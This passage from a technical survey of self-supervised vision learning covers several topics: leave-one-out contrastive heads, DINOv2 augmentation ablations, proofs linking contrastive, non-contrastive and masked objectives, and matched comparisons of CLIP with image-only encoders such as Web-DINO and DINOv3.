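*What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), which gives MoCo several projection heads. One head learns to be invariant to every augmentation, and each of the others learns to be invariant to all but one. For the colour head, for example, two views count as a match only if they received the same colour change. All the heads share one encoder, so it must keep the information that each head uses.

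Adding random rotations to ordinary MoCo's augmentations reduced a linear probe's accuracy at identifying an image's rotation from 61.1% to 43.3%. LooC, also trained with rotations, reached 65.2%. On 100 ImageNet classes, LooC's accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 79.4% for MoCo with rotations and 81.0% for MoCo without them.

On other tasks, much of the improvement came from extra augmentations and larger heads. A version of LooC that combines the outputs of its heads identified 46.1% of plant and animal species, compared with 36.2% for ordinary MoCo. When Xiao and colleagues trained both methods with the same augmentations and also gave MoCo several heads, LooC scored 45.9% and MoCo 43.4%. On flowers, with ten training examples per species, LooC scored 81.9% and MoCo 80.5%.

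A related approach, the equivariant objective, aims to make the representation change predictably when the input changes. For example, rotating an image might rotate its representation instead of leaving it unchanged. "Improving Transferability of Representations" works toward this by training the network to predict how the augmentations of two views differ.

Researchers have also used separate heads or subspaces for data other than ordinary photographs. *Seasonal Contrast* (2021) uses them to keep information about changes over time in satellite images, and *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) to keep information about how chosen augmentations affect music. *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models* (2026) instead uses labels to define matching pairs and gives each factor its own subspace. All these methods still require someone to choose in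 advance which information to keep.

### Do large models need hand-designed augmentations?

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, trained DINOv2 models with four sets of augmentations. The "original" set included crops, colour changes and blur. The "shared" set also included colour changes and blur, but applied them identically to every view of an image, so training did not push the network to ignore them. The other two sets used only crops, one with random resizing and one without.

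The table gives linear probe accuracy for ViT-Large models trained on 142 million images. Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2 with and without its masked image modelling.

| Augmentations | ImageNet, with masking, % | ImageNet, without masking, % | Species, with masking, % | Species, without masking, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 84.0 | 73.6 | 74.7 |
| Shared | 84.0 | 82.6 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
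| Crop and resize | 83.5 | 82.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| Crop only | 83.4 | 82.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |

In a model trained with masking, removing every augmentation except crops lowered ImageNet accuracy by one percentage point. SimCLR and BYOL had lost 27.6 and 13.1 points when trained on ImageNet with only crops and resizing. Moutakanni and colleagues argue that augmentations help mainly by adding variety to the training data. When they trained on ImageNet, their smallest dataset, applying the same augmentations to every view of an image came within 1.3 points of the original setup, while crops alone did considerably worse. The gap nearly closed with larger datasets.

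Training settings also affect how well a model learns without augmentations. A DINOv2 trained on ordinary ImageNet with only crops and resizing reached 49.6% with settings chosen for large datasets and 78.7% with settings chosen for ImageNet. Some of the losses that earlier papers attributed to missing augmentations may therefore have come from settings that researchers had tuned with augmentations switched on.

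Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can encode different information. Moutakanni and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between representations of 16 augmented versions of an image. It was 0.69 for the model trained with the original augmentations, 0.64 with the shared set and 0.56 with crops only, so the augmentations made the model less sensitive to such changes. Among models trained on ImageNet-22k, using only crops raised accuracy on traffic signs from 80.3% to 85.1% but lowered it on logos from 80.1% to 76.9%.

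These results show that a model can learn to recognise objects without learning to ignore colour changes. This is compatible with the theorem on content and style, since both colour and object class count as content when crops are the only augmentation, and a model with enough capacity can encode both. But DINOv2 is non-contrastive, and even in the simplest setting it was trained to match different crops of an image. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SimCLR or MoCo would avoid the colour shortcut if they trained on as many images.

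## Are the self-supervised objectives mathematically equivalent?

SimCLR pushes the outputs for different images apart, while Barlow Twins and VICReg make different output dimensions uncorrelated. With suitable normalisation, these goals are the same up to a constant. Since 2021, researchers have proved results that link self-supervised losses to each other, to older statistical methods and to supervised learning. Most of the proofs describe the outputs that would minimise a loss, which training may not reach, and each relies on its own assumptions.

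### Contrastive learning as graph clustering

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) starts from a graph of every possible augmented image, including images outside the training set. The weight of the edge between two images is the probability that augmenting one random photograph twice produces both. Two crops of a cat may share an edge, but a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog almost never do. Images of two very different French bulldogs can still be connected through a chain of other bulldog images in which neighbours look more alike.

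Spectral clustering, an older method, finds groups in such a graph from the leading eigenvectors of its table of edge weights. HaoChen and colleagues designed a contrastive loss that recovers the same eigenvectors:

loss = −2 · average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

Here f is the network's output, x⁺ is another view of the same photograph and x⁻ is a view of a random one. Let w(x, x′) be the weight of the edge between x and x′, and w(x) the total weight of x's edges. If A has entries w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)) and F has rows √w(x)·f(x), expanding the square in ‖A − FFᵀ‖² gives this loss plus a constant. The FFᵀ that best approximates A uses A's k leading eigenvectors, where k is the number of output dimensions.

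Suppose the dataset has only two photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog, each with two equally likely views. The loss is lowest if the network outputs, for example, (√2, 0) for both cat views and (0, √2) for both dog views. The first term is then −4. Two views drawn independently come from the same photograph half the time, so the second term is 2 and the loss is −2. If the network output (1, 0) for every view, the loss would be −1.

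This leads to a guarantee for linear probes. It assumes that a classifier can predict the label from an augmented view with a small error α, that the graph has fewer than k/2 clusters, and that the network can represent a minimiser of the loss. The probe's error is then at most about α/ρ², where ρ measures how well connected each cluster is internally. Unlike some earlier proofs, this one doesn't assume that the two views are independent given the class.

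The guarantee doesn't cover SimCLR, because SimCLR's InfoNCE loss contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials instead of the spectral loss's average of squares. HaoChen and colleagues still found that the two losses perform similarly in practice.

### Comparing images or comparing dimensions

Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved a more direct link between the two families in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. The outputs for a batch form a table Z, with a row for each image and a column for each dimension. A contrastive criterion sums the squared dot products between different rows, and a non-contrastive criterion sums those between different columns.

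Take three images with the outputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The dot products between rows form a 3-by-3 table, ZZᵀ, and those between columns form a 2-by-2 table, ZᵀZ. Their squared entries have the same total:

| Table | Off the diagonal (the criterion) | On the diagonal (set by lengths) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZZᵀ, comparing images | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| ZᵀZ, comparing dimensions | 2 | 8 | 10 |

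The totals are equal for any Z, so

contrastive criterion + Σ (row length)⁴ = non-contrastive criterion + Σ (column length)⁴

This needs no assumptions about the network or the data. If all rows have length 1 and all columns have equal length, both sums are constants, so whatever minimises one criterion also minimises the other.

Real methods usually fix only one set of lengths. SimCLR normalises the rows and Barlow Twins normalises the columns, so the other sum can vary, but in practice it varies little. For a SimCLR network with 512 outputs and 1,024 ImageNet photographs, the sum over columns was 2,061, where the possible values ranged from 2,048 to over a million.

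Both families have a term for matching views and a term that prevents collapse, and the theorem covers only the latter. The spectral loss, Barlow Twins and VICReg fit the theorem, but SimCLR fits only loosely, because it rewards similarities below zero as well as near zero. The links to MoCo, BYOL and DINO are informal.

Garrido and colleagues tested the theory by turning VICReg into SimCLR one step at a time. They trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet with the same augmentations for each method, but tuned the settings separately. Replacing VICReg's squares with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials changed accuracy from 68.1% to 68.0%, and then comparing images instead of dimensions changed it to 67.9%. SimCLR reached 66.3% with its original settings, but changing the temperature and learning rate raised this to 68.6%. Part of the earlier gap came from a mistake in popular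 SimCLR code, which made the gradients too small when training ran on several processors.

Three versions of SimCLR were equally accurate but differed in the geometry of the projection head's output. The original used about 256 of the 512 output dimensions, a version that took the absolute values of the similarities used almost all of them, and a version that squared the similarities used about 64.

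### Laplacian eigenmaps and other classical methods

Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, describe the training task by a table G, with a 1 for every pair of images that should match and a 0 elsewhere. VICReg's invariance term is then proportional to

Σ G_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖²

where z_i is the output for image i. Laplacian eigenmaps, a classical method for drawing a graph, minimises the same quantity while keeping the points spread out. To solve for VICReg's optimum exactly, Balestriero and LeCun replaced its variance penalty with a squared one. They also linked SimCLR to ISOMAP, which tries to preserve distances across the whole dataset, and Barlow Twins to canonical correlation analysis.

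At the optimum, all these methods learn the patterns across images that G determines, up to a rotation of the output. If G matched every pair of images with the same label, the optimum would be the supervised one, again up to a rotation. But the methods differ in how many dimensions they use. SimCLR and Barlow Twins force the output to have the same rank as G, while VICReg's output can have full rank if its loss weights are chosen suitably.

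The difference matters when the matching pairs are poorly suited to a later task, for example when they are made with colour jitter but the task is to distinguish flower species that differ only in colour. In such cases, Balestriero and LeCun, whose framework unifies the methods, recommend VICReg with a small invariance weight.

### Does masked image modelling match views too?

MAE has no term that compares images, but Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *How Mask Matters*, showed that it does some matching implicitly. Suppose two pictures have different visible patches but the same hidden ones. The network has to produce the same output for both, so training pulls their outputs together as if they were a matching pair. The result is

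MAE loss ≥ ½ · alignment loss − ε + constant

The alignment loss is minus the average similarity between the outputs of such pairs. The proof normalises the outputs and assumes that any reasonable decoder could be paired with some encoder to reproduce the encoder's input with an error of at most ε. The result applies to the decoder's output, and extends to the encoder's only if the decoder doesn't stretch or shrink distances too much.

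This is a lower bound, not an equivalence. A low MAE loss implies aligned pairs, but the converse doesn't hold. An encoder that gave every image the same representation would align the pairs perfectly, yet its MAE loss would be at least the variance of the hidden patches. The argument also relies on an idealised set of possible images, like the one about HaoChen and colleagues' graph, because two real photographs rarely have identical hidden patches.

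Masking seems essential to what MAE learns. Without it, linear probe accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 61.2% to 17.4%. The theory also led Zhang and colleagues to look for dimensional collapse in MAE, and adding a term that spreads out the features improved MAE's linear probe accuracy.

*Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2023) explains MAE without reference to matching. It models an image as generated by a hierarchy of hidden variables and proves that MAE can recover some of them. The masking ratio and patch size determine which variables it recovers, and therefore how abstract the representation is.

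### How close is contrastive learning to supervised learning?

Contrastive learning treats other images of the same class as non-matching, even though a classifier would group them together. With ten equally common classes, two random images share a class 10% of the time. With 1,000 such classes, they do so only 0.1% of the time, so removing same-class images from the comparison hardly changes the loss.

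Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, turned this into a bound. They used a variant of InfoNCE that leaves the matching pair out of the denominator, and compared it with a "negatives-only" supervised loss that also leaves out images of the same class. For C equally common classes,

0 ≤ contrastive loss − negatives-only loss ≤ log(1 + e²/(C − 1))

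The bound is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. It holds for any network and any augmentations. The factor e² covers the worst case, where same-class images have a similarity of 1 and all others have a similarity of −1.

That formula is for a temperature of 1. At a temperature τ, the same argument gives e^(2/τ) in place of e², which is about 485 million at τ = 0.1. For 1,000 classes, this raises the bound from 0.007 to 13, which is too large to be informative. The actual gap may be much smaller, since trained networks are unlikely to be close to the worst case.

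The closeness of the losses also can't by itself explain why a network groups spaniels with spaniels. As Luthra and colleagues note, the bound holds for every labelling with the same class sizes, so it would hold equally if someone sorted the images into 1,000 groups at random. The network's grouping must depend on something else, such as the connections between similar images in HaoChen and colleagues' graph.

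If the outputs can take any values, the negatives-only loss reaches its minimum at neural collapse. A contrastive network can't collapse onto every possible labelling at once, but a linear probe may work well without such collapse. Luthra and colleagues proved that a probe's error depends mainly on how much each class varies along the line to another class's average. Suppose two classes each have a variance equal to the squared distance between their averages, spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions. Then 1/2,048 of that variance lies along the line, and the upper bound on the error is 29% with 100 labelled images per class and 3.5% with 1,000.

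Similar losses could still lead to different networks. In *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) tested this by training pairs of ResNet-50s from the same starting weights, with the same batches and augmentations. After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, CKA was 0.87 between the contrastive and negatives-only networks, but 0.043 between the contrastive network and one trained with ordinary supervised contrastive learning.

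The large difference comes from how each loss uses labels. Ordinary supervised contrastive learning pulls all images of a class together, while the negatives-only loss stops pushing them apart but still pulls together only views of the same image. So contrastive learning is close to a weak form of supervision, not to supervised learning in general. Sharing starting weights and batches may also raise the score, so 0.87 can't be compared with a baseline from different seeds.

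The networks' weights moved steadily apart during training even though their representations stayed similar. Luthra and colleagues proved a lower bound on CKA for a simplified form of training that updates the similarities between images directly. The bound predicts closer agreement with more classes and higher temperatures, and the experiments confirmed both. But after the first few passes of large-scale training, the bound can become too weak to guarantee any agreement, and the measured agreement also fell when training went on much longer.

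### One formula for many losses

Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, write more than 23 methods as a single loss:

loss = average over i of Σ_j p(j|i) log [p(j|i)/q(j|i)]

For each input i, p is the target distribution over its neighbours, and q is the distribution the network produces. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. In SimCLR, p puts all its weight on the other view of the same image. In supervised contrastive learning, p spreads its weight over images with the same label, and in CLIP it links images and captions. The "neighbours" are classes in ordinary classification and tokens in masked language modelling.

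In the earlier InfoNCE example, q was 0.73 for the matching view and 0.15 and 0.12 for the other two images. InfoNCE uses p = (1, 0, 0), so the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the second image has the same label, supervised contrastive learning uses p = (½, ½, 0), and the loss is 0.42. The formula is the same, but InfoNCE pushes the second image away, while supervised contrastive learning pulls it closer.

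I-Con therefore gives these losses a common form without making them equivalent. Researchers can use it to move ideas between methods, as Alshammari and colleagues did to improve the best previous accuracy at classifying ImageNet without labels by eight percentage points. However, VICReg fits only without its covariance term, and I-Con's list of methods doesn't include masked image reconstruction.

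### A proof that two objectives lead to different attention

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, studied the training process and found a difference between masked reconstruction and contrastive learning. They modeled each image as one large "global" area and several small "local" ones, with all the patches in an area sharing a feature. The network is a one-layer vision transformer with one attention head.

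In an image split into 100 patches, 60 might show a dog and 10 might show leaves. At the start of training, every patch attends equally to all patches, so the dog gets 60% of the attention. The model can match two views of the image if every patch attends to the dog. This signal is already the strongest, so contrastive training amplifies it until all patches attend to the dog, wherever they are in the image.

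Masked reconstruction can't succeed this way, because the dog doesn't help fill in a missing leaf. The network has to learn to make patches in the leafy area attend to visible leaves. If the global area is much larger than the local ones, this happens in two phases, with these patches first attending less to the dog and then more to other leaves.

Both kinds of training approach the lowest possible loss in this model, so a failure of optimisation doesn't explain the difference. Both also use random masking as their only augmentation, which helps separate the effect of the loss from the effects of colour changes and blur. But the model is very simple, with features that are perpendicular to each other and an attention mechanism that is partly fixed. The contrastive version also computes attention slightly differently.

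The prediction matches the attention patterns that Park and colleagues found in real networks. Huang and colleagues measured how much the most-attended patches differ between positions in the last layers of four ViT-Base models. Attention was more varied in MAE than in MoCo v3, DINO or a supervised model. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' bound, since a network can align matching views and still keep the local detail it needs for reconstruction.

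### Do self-supervised networks have high CKA with each other?

Experiments have given conflicting results on how similar the learned representations are. Garrido and colleagues computed CKA between networks trained with VICReg, SimCLR and their two intermediate methods, and found scores about as high as those between networks trained with the same method but different output sizes. Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022), in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, found low CKA between self-supervised methods and concluded that these methods differ substantially, though the supervised model tended to be the most different.

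Garrido and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in projection heads and augmentations among the networks that Gwilliam and Shrivastava compared. This is plausible because augmentations strongly affect what a contrastive network encodes, but Garrido's team didn't test it by varying those factors while keeping the losses fixed. Their comparison was narrow, as two of the four methods were hybrids of the other two. It provides good evidence that SimCLR and VICReg learn similar representations under matched conditions, but little evidence about BYOL or DINO and none about MAE.

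### What does a shared optimum guarantee?

Identifiability results concern how far a model's predictions determine its representations. Classifiers and next-token models both predict a label or token y with probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the representation and g(y) is a learned vector for y.

Suppose two such models make exactly the same predictions. The ratio between the probabilities of any two labels is then equal in both, so for every input x and label y,

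f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x)·[g′(y) − g′(y₀)]

where y₀ is any fixed label. If the label vectors vary in every dimension, this gives f(x) = A f′(x), with the same invertible matrix A for all inputs. A linear probe therefore works equally well on both, although CKA between them can be below 1.

Two trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, and almost equal predictions guarantee much less about how similar their representations are. Suppose two networks have one-dimensional representations, with g = 5 for "cat" and −5 for "dog". One represents photographs of two cats and a dog as 1, 3 and −1, and the other represents them as 3, 1 and −1. Both give the right label a probability above 0.9999 for every photograph, and their predictions differ by less than 0.0001, but the CKA between their representations is 0.25. Scaling up g brings the predictions closer without changing the representations.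 *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) uses a construction of this kind to prove that the divergence between two models' predictions can approach zero while their representations remain different.

A proof that two losses have the same optimum rules out the possibility that networks differ because the losses reward different outputs. It doesn't prove that networks with nearly optimal losses have similar representations, or that their encoders beneath the projection head are the same. For SimCLR and VICReg, the evidence for these similarities comes from training networks with each method under matched conditions.

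## Does language supervision give vision models features that images alone do not?

Systems that answer questions about pictures usually join an image encoder to a language model. For years, CLIP and its variants worked better in these systems than encoders trained only on images. Captions may have taught them features that images alone can't, but CLIP was also trained on far more data. The original CLIP processed 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, while the original DINO, an image-only model, processed 384 million, all from ImageNet. ImageNet photographs mostly show one main object, whereas CLIP's images came from the web and often included text, as in signs, labels and diagrams.

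Two groups tried to separate these explanations in 2025 by training both kinds of encoder on the same images.

### A matched comparison on 10 million images

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images for 20 passes each. Both used a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, but only CLIP received the captions. The table gives linear probe accuracy for these two encoders and for the official releases.

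| Model | ImageNet, % | Car models, % | Flowers, % | Bird species, % | ImageNetV2, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official CLIP | 79.5 | 80.8 | 89.7 | 74.9 | 68.9 |
| Official DINO | 76.1 | 61.2 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 65.5 |
| Matched CLIP | 65.8 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| Matched DINO | 66.4 | 54.1 | 80.7 | 43.0 | 53.5 |

The official CLIP's lead over DINO on ImageNet disappears when both models are trained on the same data. CLIP's larger dataset can't explain its lead on cars, which is 19.6 points between the official models and 20.6 between the matched ones. CLIP also led on birds (the CUB dataset), but DINO was slightly better on flowers, so captions don't help with every task that requires fine distinctions. Web captions may name a car's make and model more often than a flower's species.

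The matched models did equally well on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the ImageNet classes. This agrees with a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, which concluded that CLIP's robustness to unfamiliar images comes from its training data.

The matched models differed in more than their use of captions. CLIP uses a contrastive loss, while DINO uses a non-contrastive loss and requires augmented views of each image. Some of the gap on cars could therefore come from differences between the objectives that are unrelated to language.

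Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, compared training on captions with training on class labels. They took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and trained one copy to name bird species and another to generate descriptions of the birds. They then fine-tuned both copies to name the species. Training on captions did not improve accuracy, but it made the model's predictions rely more on annotated parts of the bird, such as the beak and wings, and less on the background. The captions described the birds' appearance without mentioning the species or the background, so this result may depend on their content as much as on the use of language.

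### Image pairs on which CLIP and DINO disagree

Liu and colleagues compared the matched CLIP and DINO encoders by searching their training set for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same text, even when the style or setting differed. Pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours or visual style.

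They then tested this on two small sets of images. Among pictures of different letters and digits, the average cosine similarity was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP separated the characters better. Among simple patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. This difference is too small to be strong evidence, especially as cosine similarities in two different spaces are not directly comparable. Comparing the two sets within each model avoids this problem, and the average similarity was 0.40 higher for characters than for patterns in DINO but only 0.22 higher in CLIP.

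DINO's sensitivity to colour is surprising because DINO, unlike CLIP, is normally trained on images whose colours have been altered. Captions may do more than these alterations to make a model ignore colour, since two photographs with the same caption can have completely different colours.

### What changes when a language model uses the encoder?

Liu and colleagues also used the LLaVA-1.5 system to connect each encoder to each of two language models, Vicuna and Qwen2, both with 7 billion parameters. They tested the combined models on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets.

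| Language model | Encoder | General, % | Reasoning, % | Documents and charts, % | Reading text, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | CLIP | 46.2 | 41.2 | 33.2 | 47.5 |
| Vicuna | DINO | 46.2 | 41.5 | 33.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2 | CLIP | 57.9 | 47.7 | 40.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2 | DINO | 54.0 | 47.6 | 39.9 | 47.6 |

When the language model was Vicuna, CLIP's only clear advantage was in reading text, such as the title on a book cover. Replacing Vicuna with Qwen2 cut that advantage from 7.5 points to 3.8 and gave CLIP a 3.9-point lead on general questions. The apparent benefit of language supervision thus depends partly on how well the language model can use the encoder's features.

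The form of the language supervision mattered less. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered the average score with Vicuna from 41.4% to 40.8%, and replacing CLIP's text encoder with a frozen, already trained Vicuna lowered it to 40.5%.

### Does CLIP's advantage survive at larger scale?

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, ran a similar comparison with much larger models. They trained encoders with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion web images. Web-DINO used DINOv2's objective and Web-MAE used MAE's, while the CLIP models were also trained on the images' captions. The researchers then froze each encoder, connected it to the language model Llama 3 and tested it on 16 sets of questions. "Text" in the table is the average of the four sets about written text, charts and documents.

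| Parameters | CLIP, all | Web-DINO, all | Web-MAE, all | CLIP, text | Web-DINO, text | Web-MAE, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 36.5 | 23.3 | 26.5 |
| 2 billion | 53.0 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 36.1 | 26.8 | 30.2 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 36.8 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 32.7 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 | – | 35.3 | 31.4 | – |

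Web-DINO overtook CLIP on the overall average at 5 billion parameters, but only by 0.3 points. Scores on a single maths test varied by eight points between CLIP models of different sizes, which is enough to move the average by half a point. The trend is better evidence than the exact size at which Web-DINO moved ahead, because Web-DINO improved with each increase in size while CLIP hardly changed.

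CLIP still led on text at every size, though its lead fell from 13 points to 4. Training the largest Web-DINO on 8 billion examples instead of 2 billion raised its text score to 39.4 and its average to 55.2. Fan and colleagues report that this closed the gap with a CLIP of the same size. Web-MAE was better than Web-DINO at reading text but worse at most other tasks. This fits the finding that masked image modelling preserves more local detail.

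The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 86 million parameters on 200 million examples, while the smallest models in Fan and colleagues' comparison had 1 billion parameters and 2 billion training examples. CLIP was better at reading text in images at both sizes, but a larger image-only model could catch up if its training images contained text. Size alone didn't help. When Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO on ImageNet, its average score stayed near 46 from 1 billion to 5 billion parameters.

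Linear probe results on cars and birds also suggest that the content of the training images matters. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report that the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO reached 95.0% on cars, only 1.5 points below SigLIP 2, but 78.9% on birds, where SigLIP 2 reached 90.3%. The much smaller DINOv2, whose training set included a million images chosen for their similarity to those in the bird dataset, reached 91.6% on birds.

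Both studies matched the number of images more closely than the amount of computation. DINO's training passes several crops of each image through the network, so each example takes more computation than in CLIP.

### CLIP's blind spots

In 2024, Tong and colleagues built a test called MMVP from pairs of images that CLIP represents as nearly identical despite visible differences, such as the direction an animal is facing. As model size increased from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, the score of Fan and colleagues' CLIP on this test rose from 37.3% to 39.3%, while Web-DINO's rose from 37.3% to 48.0%.

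MMVP has only 150 pairs, so the final gap is just 13 pairs, and a test built from CLIP's failures is likely to favour other models. But the largest Web-DINO also scored about five points higher than the largest CLIP on each of three other tests of visual detail and spatial arrangement.

These weaknesses don't follow from language supervision alone. SigLIP 2 scored 49.3% on MMVP with larger images, and an MAE trained on ImageNet images scored 27.3%. Other losses, better data or higher resolution can lead an encoder to represent which way a dog is facing, even if captions rarely mention it.

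### Can an encoder learn to read without captions?

Fan and colleagues suspected that Web-DINO was learning to read from writing in its training images. To test this, they used a small vision-language model to select the images that contained readable text, which kept 50.3% of them. A stricter filter for charts, tables or documents kept 1.3%, or about 26 million images. They then trained 2-billion-parameter models on each set for 2 billion examples, which meant repeating the 26-million-image set about 77 times.

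| Encoder and images | All questions | Charts | Mixed text reading | Text in photographs | Documents | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 53.0 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO, all images | 50.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, images with text | 53.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents | 53.7 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 | 40.4 |

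When trained on the most strictly selected images, Web-DINO beat a CLIP trained on all the images by 4.3 points on the four text tests. Most of this lead came from charts, and CLIP remained ahead on the mixed test. Selecting images this way also lowered Web-DINO's score on general questions from 72.8 to 70.7.

The experiment shows that an encoder can learn to read charts and documents without a loss that involves language. It doesn't show that image-only training is better for this purpose, because Fan and colleagues did not report results for a CLIP model trained on the selected images, which might have improved just as much.

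"Language-free" also describes Web-DINO's loss better than its whole training process, because captions influenced which images it learned from even though it never received them. Fan and colleagues took their 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, whose makers selected web images by matching their captions to a list of concepts and limited how many images each common concept could contribute. Language also influenced the filter for text in images, because the model that applied it had learned from images paired with language.

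DINOv3 depends less on captions. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion public Instagram images and used DINOv2's representations to group them and select a balanced set of 1.7 billion. They added images similar to those in chosen datasets and drew one training batch in ten from ImageNet. People had assembled ImageNet around named categories, so human concepts still shaped the training data.

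### Do image-only models learn what words mean?

In 2021, Goh and colleagues found that some neurons in CLIP, which they called "multimodal neurons", respond to a concept whether an image shows the thing itself or its written name. An encoder can distinguish written words by their shapes alone, but these neurons also connect words to their meanings. They seemed a natural result of training on captions.

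Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, found related structure in the two largest DINOv3 models. They printed 1,561 words, names and invented words on 96 photographs. For each word w, they computed

word direction = average of [f(photo with w) − f(photo with scrambled w)] − average over all words

where f is the encoder's output. Subtracting the version with scrambled lettering removes most of the effect of the photograph and of the printed patch. They then tested whether the ten nearest directions to a country's name included its capital, and whether those to a word included its synonym. In a separate test with 200 class names, they compared each name's direction with the average representation of photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

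| Encoder | Finds the capital, % | Finds the synonym, % | Finds the photographs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, base size | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| DINOv3, 0.8 billion parameters | 60.0 | 6.0 | 64.5 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 60.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |
| Web-DINO, 1 billion parameters | 0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| CLIP, base size | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.5 |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 18.3 | 6.0 | 63.0 |
| Untrained, base size | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

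The nearest word to "porsche" was "ferrari" in the 0.8-billion-parameter DINOv3 but "porch" in CLIP. Spelling therefore strongly influences even a model trained on language, and good results on one kind of meaning don't guarantee good results on another. Text encoders that received the words as text found 69% to 74% of the synonyms, far more than any vision model.

DINOv3 could have learned these associations from Instagram posts that show a word beside the thing it names, or from posts that show several related words together. Gjølbye and colleagues could not determine which. They compared released models that differed in training data and size, so their results don't isolate the effect of the training objective. The results still show that an encoder can learn to link written words to photographs without training on captions. At base size, CLIP and SigLIP 2 had this link but DINOv3 did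 not, so captions may let a much smaller model learn it.

Fan and colleagues found a broader resemblance between vision and language models, which bears on the debate about whether the two converge. Using pictures and captions from Wikipedia, they measured how closely vision models' representations of the pictures matched Llama 3.1's representations of the captions, with no training to connect the two. Web-DINO matched Llama better than a DINOv2 of the same size did. Making Web-DINO larger improved the match slightly, and training it on more examples improved it more.

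### What do image-only models still do better?

Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with the strongest available encoders, including SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which had learned from captions. They used the last layer of each model. For depth, lower numbers are better.

| Encoder | ImageNet, % | Labelling every pixel, score | Depth error | Matching points across views, % | Recognising brand logos, % |
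|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 42.7 | 0.494 | 49.4 | – |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 38.9 | 0.590 | 39.9 | 93.2 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 42.7 | 0.466 | 55.0 | – |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 49.5 | 0.372 | 60.1 | 52.9 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 55.9 | 0.309 | 64.4 | 86.0 |

DINOv3 nearly matched the caption-trained models at recognising objects and was much better on tasks that need detail at each position in the image. It also made up most of DINOv2's deficit on logos, but Perception Encoder was still ahead on five of six tasks that involve reading signs, logos or packaging.

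Captions harm spatial features less than the spatial columns suggest, because Perception Encoder's best spatial features are in its middle layers. Web-DINO's low scores also show that training without captions doesn't guarantee good spatial features. When Fan and colleagues extended its training from 2 billion examples to 8 billion, its ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, but its score for labelling every pixel fell from 49.1 to 42.1.

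Siméoni and colleagues saw the same decline while training DINOv3. The patch tokens were becoming more similar to the CLS token and losing information about their own positions. They corrected this with a loss they call Gram anchoring:

loss = ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖²

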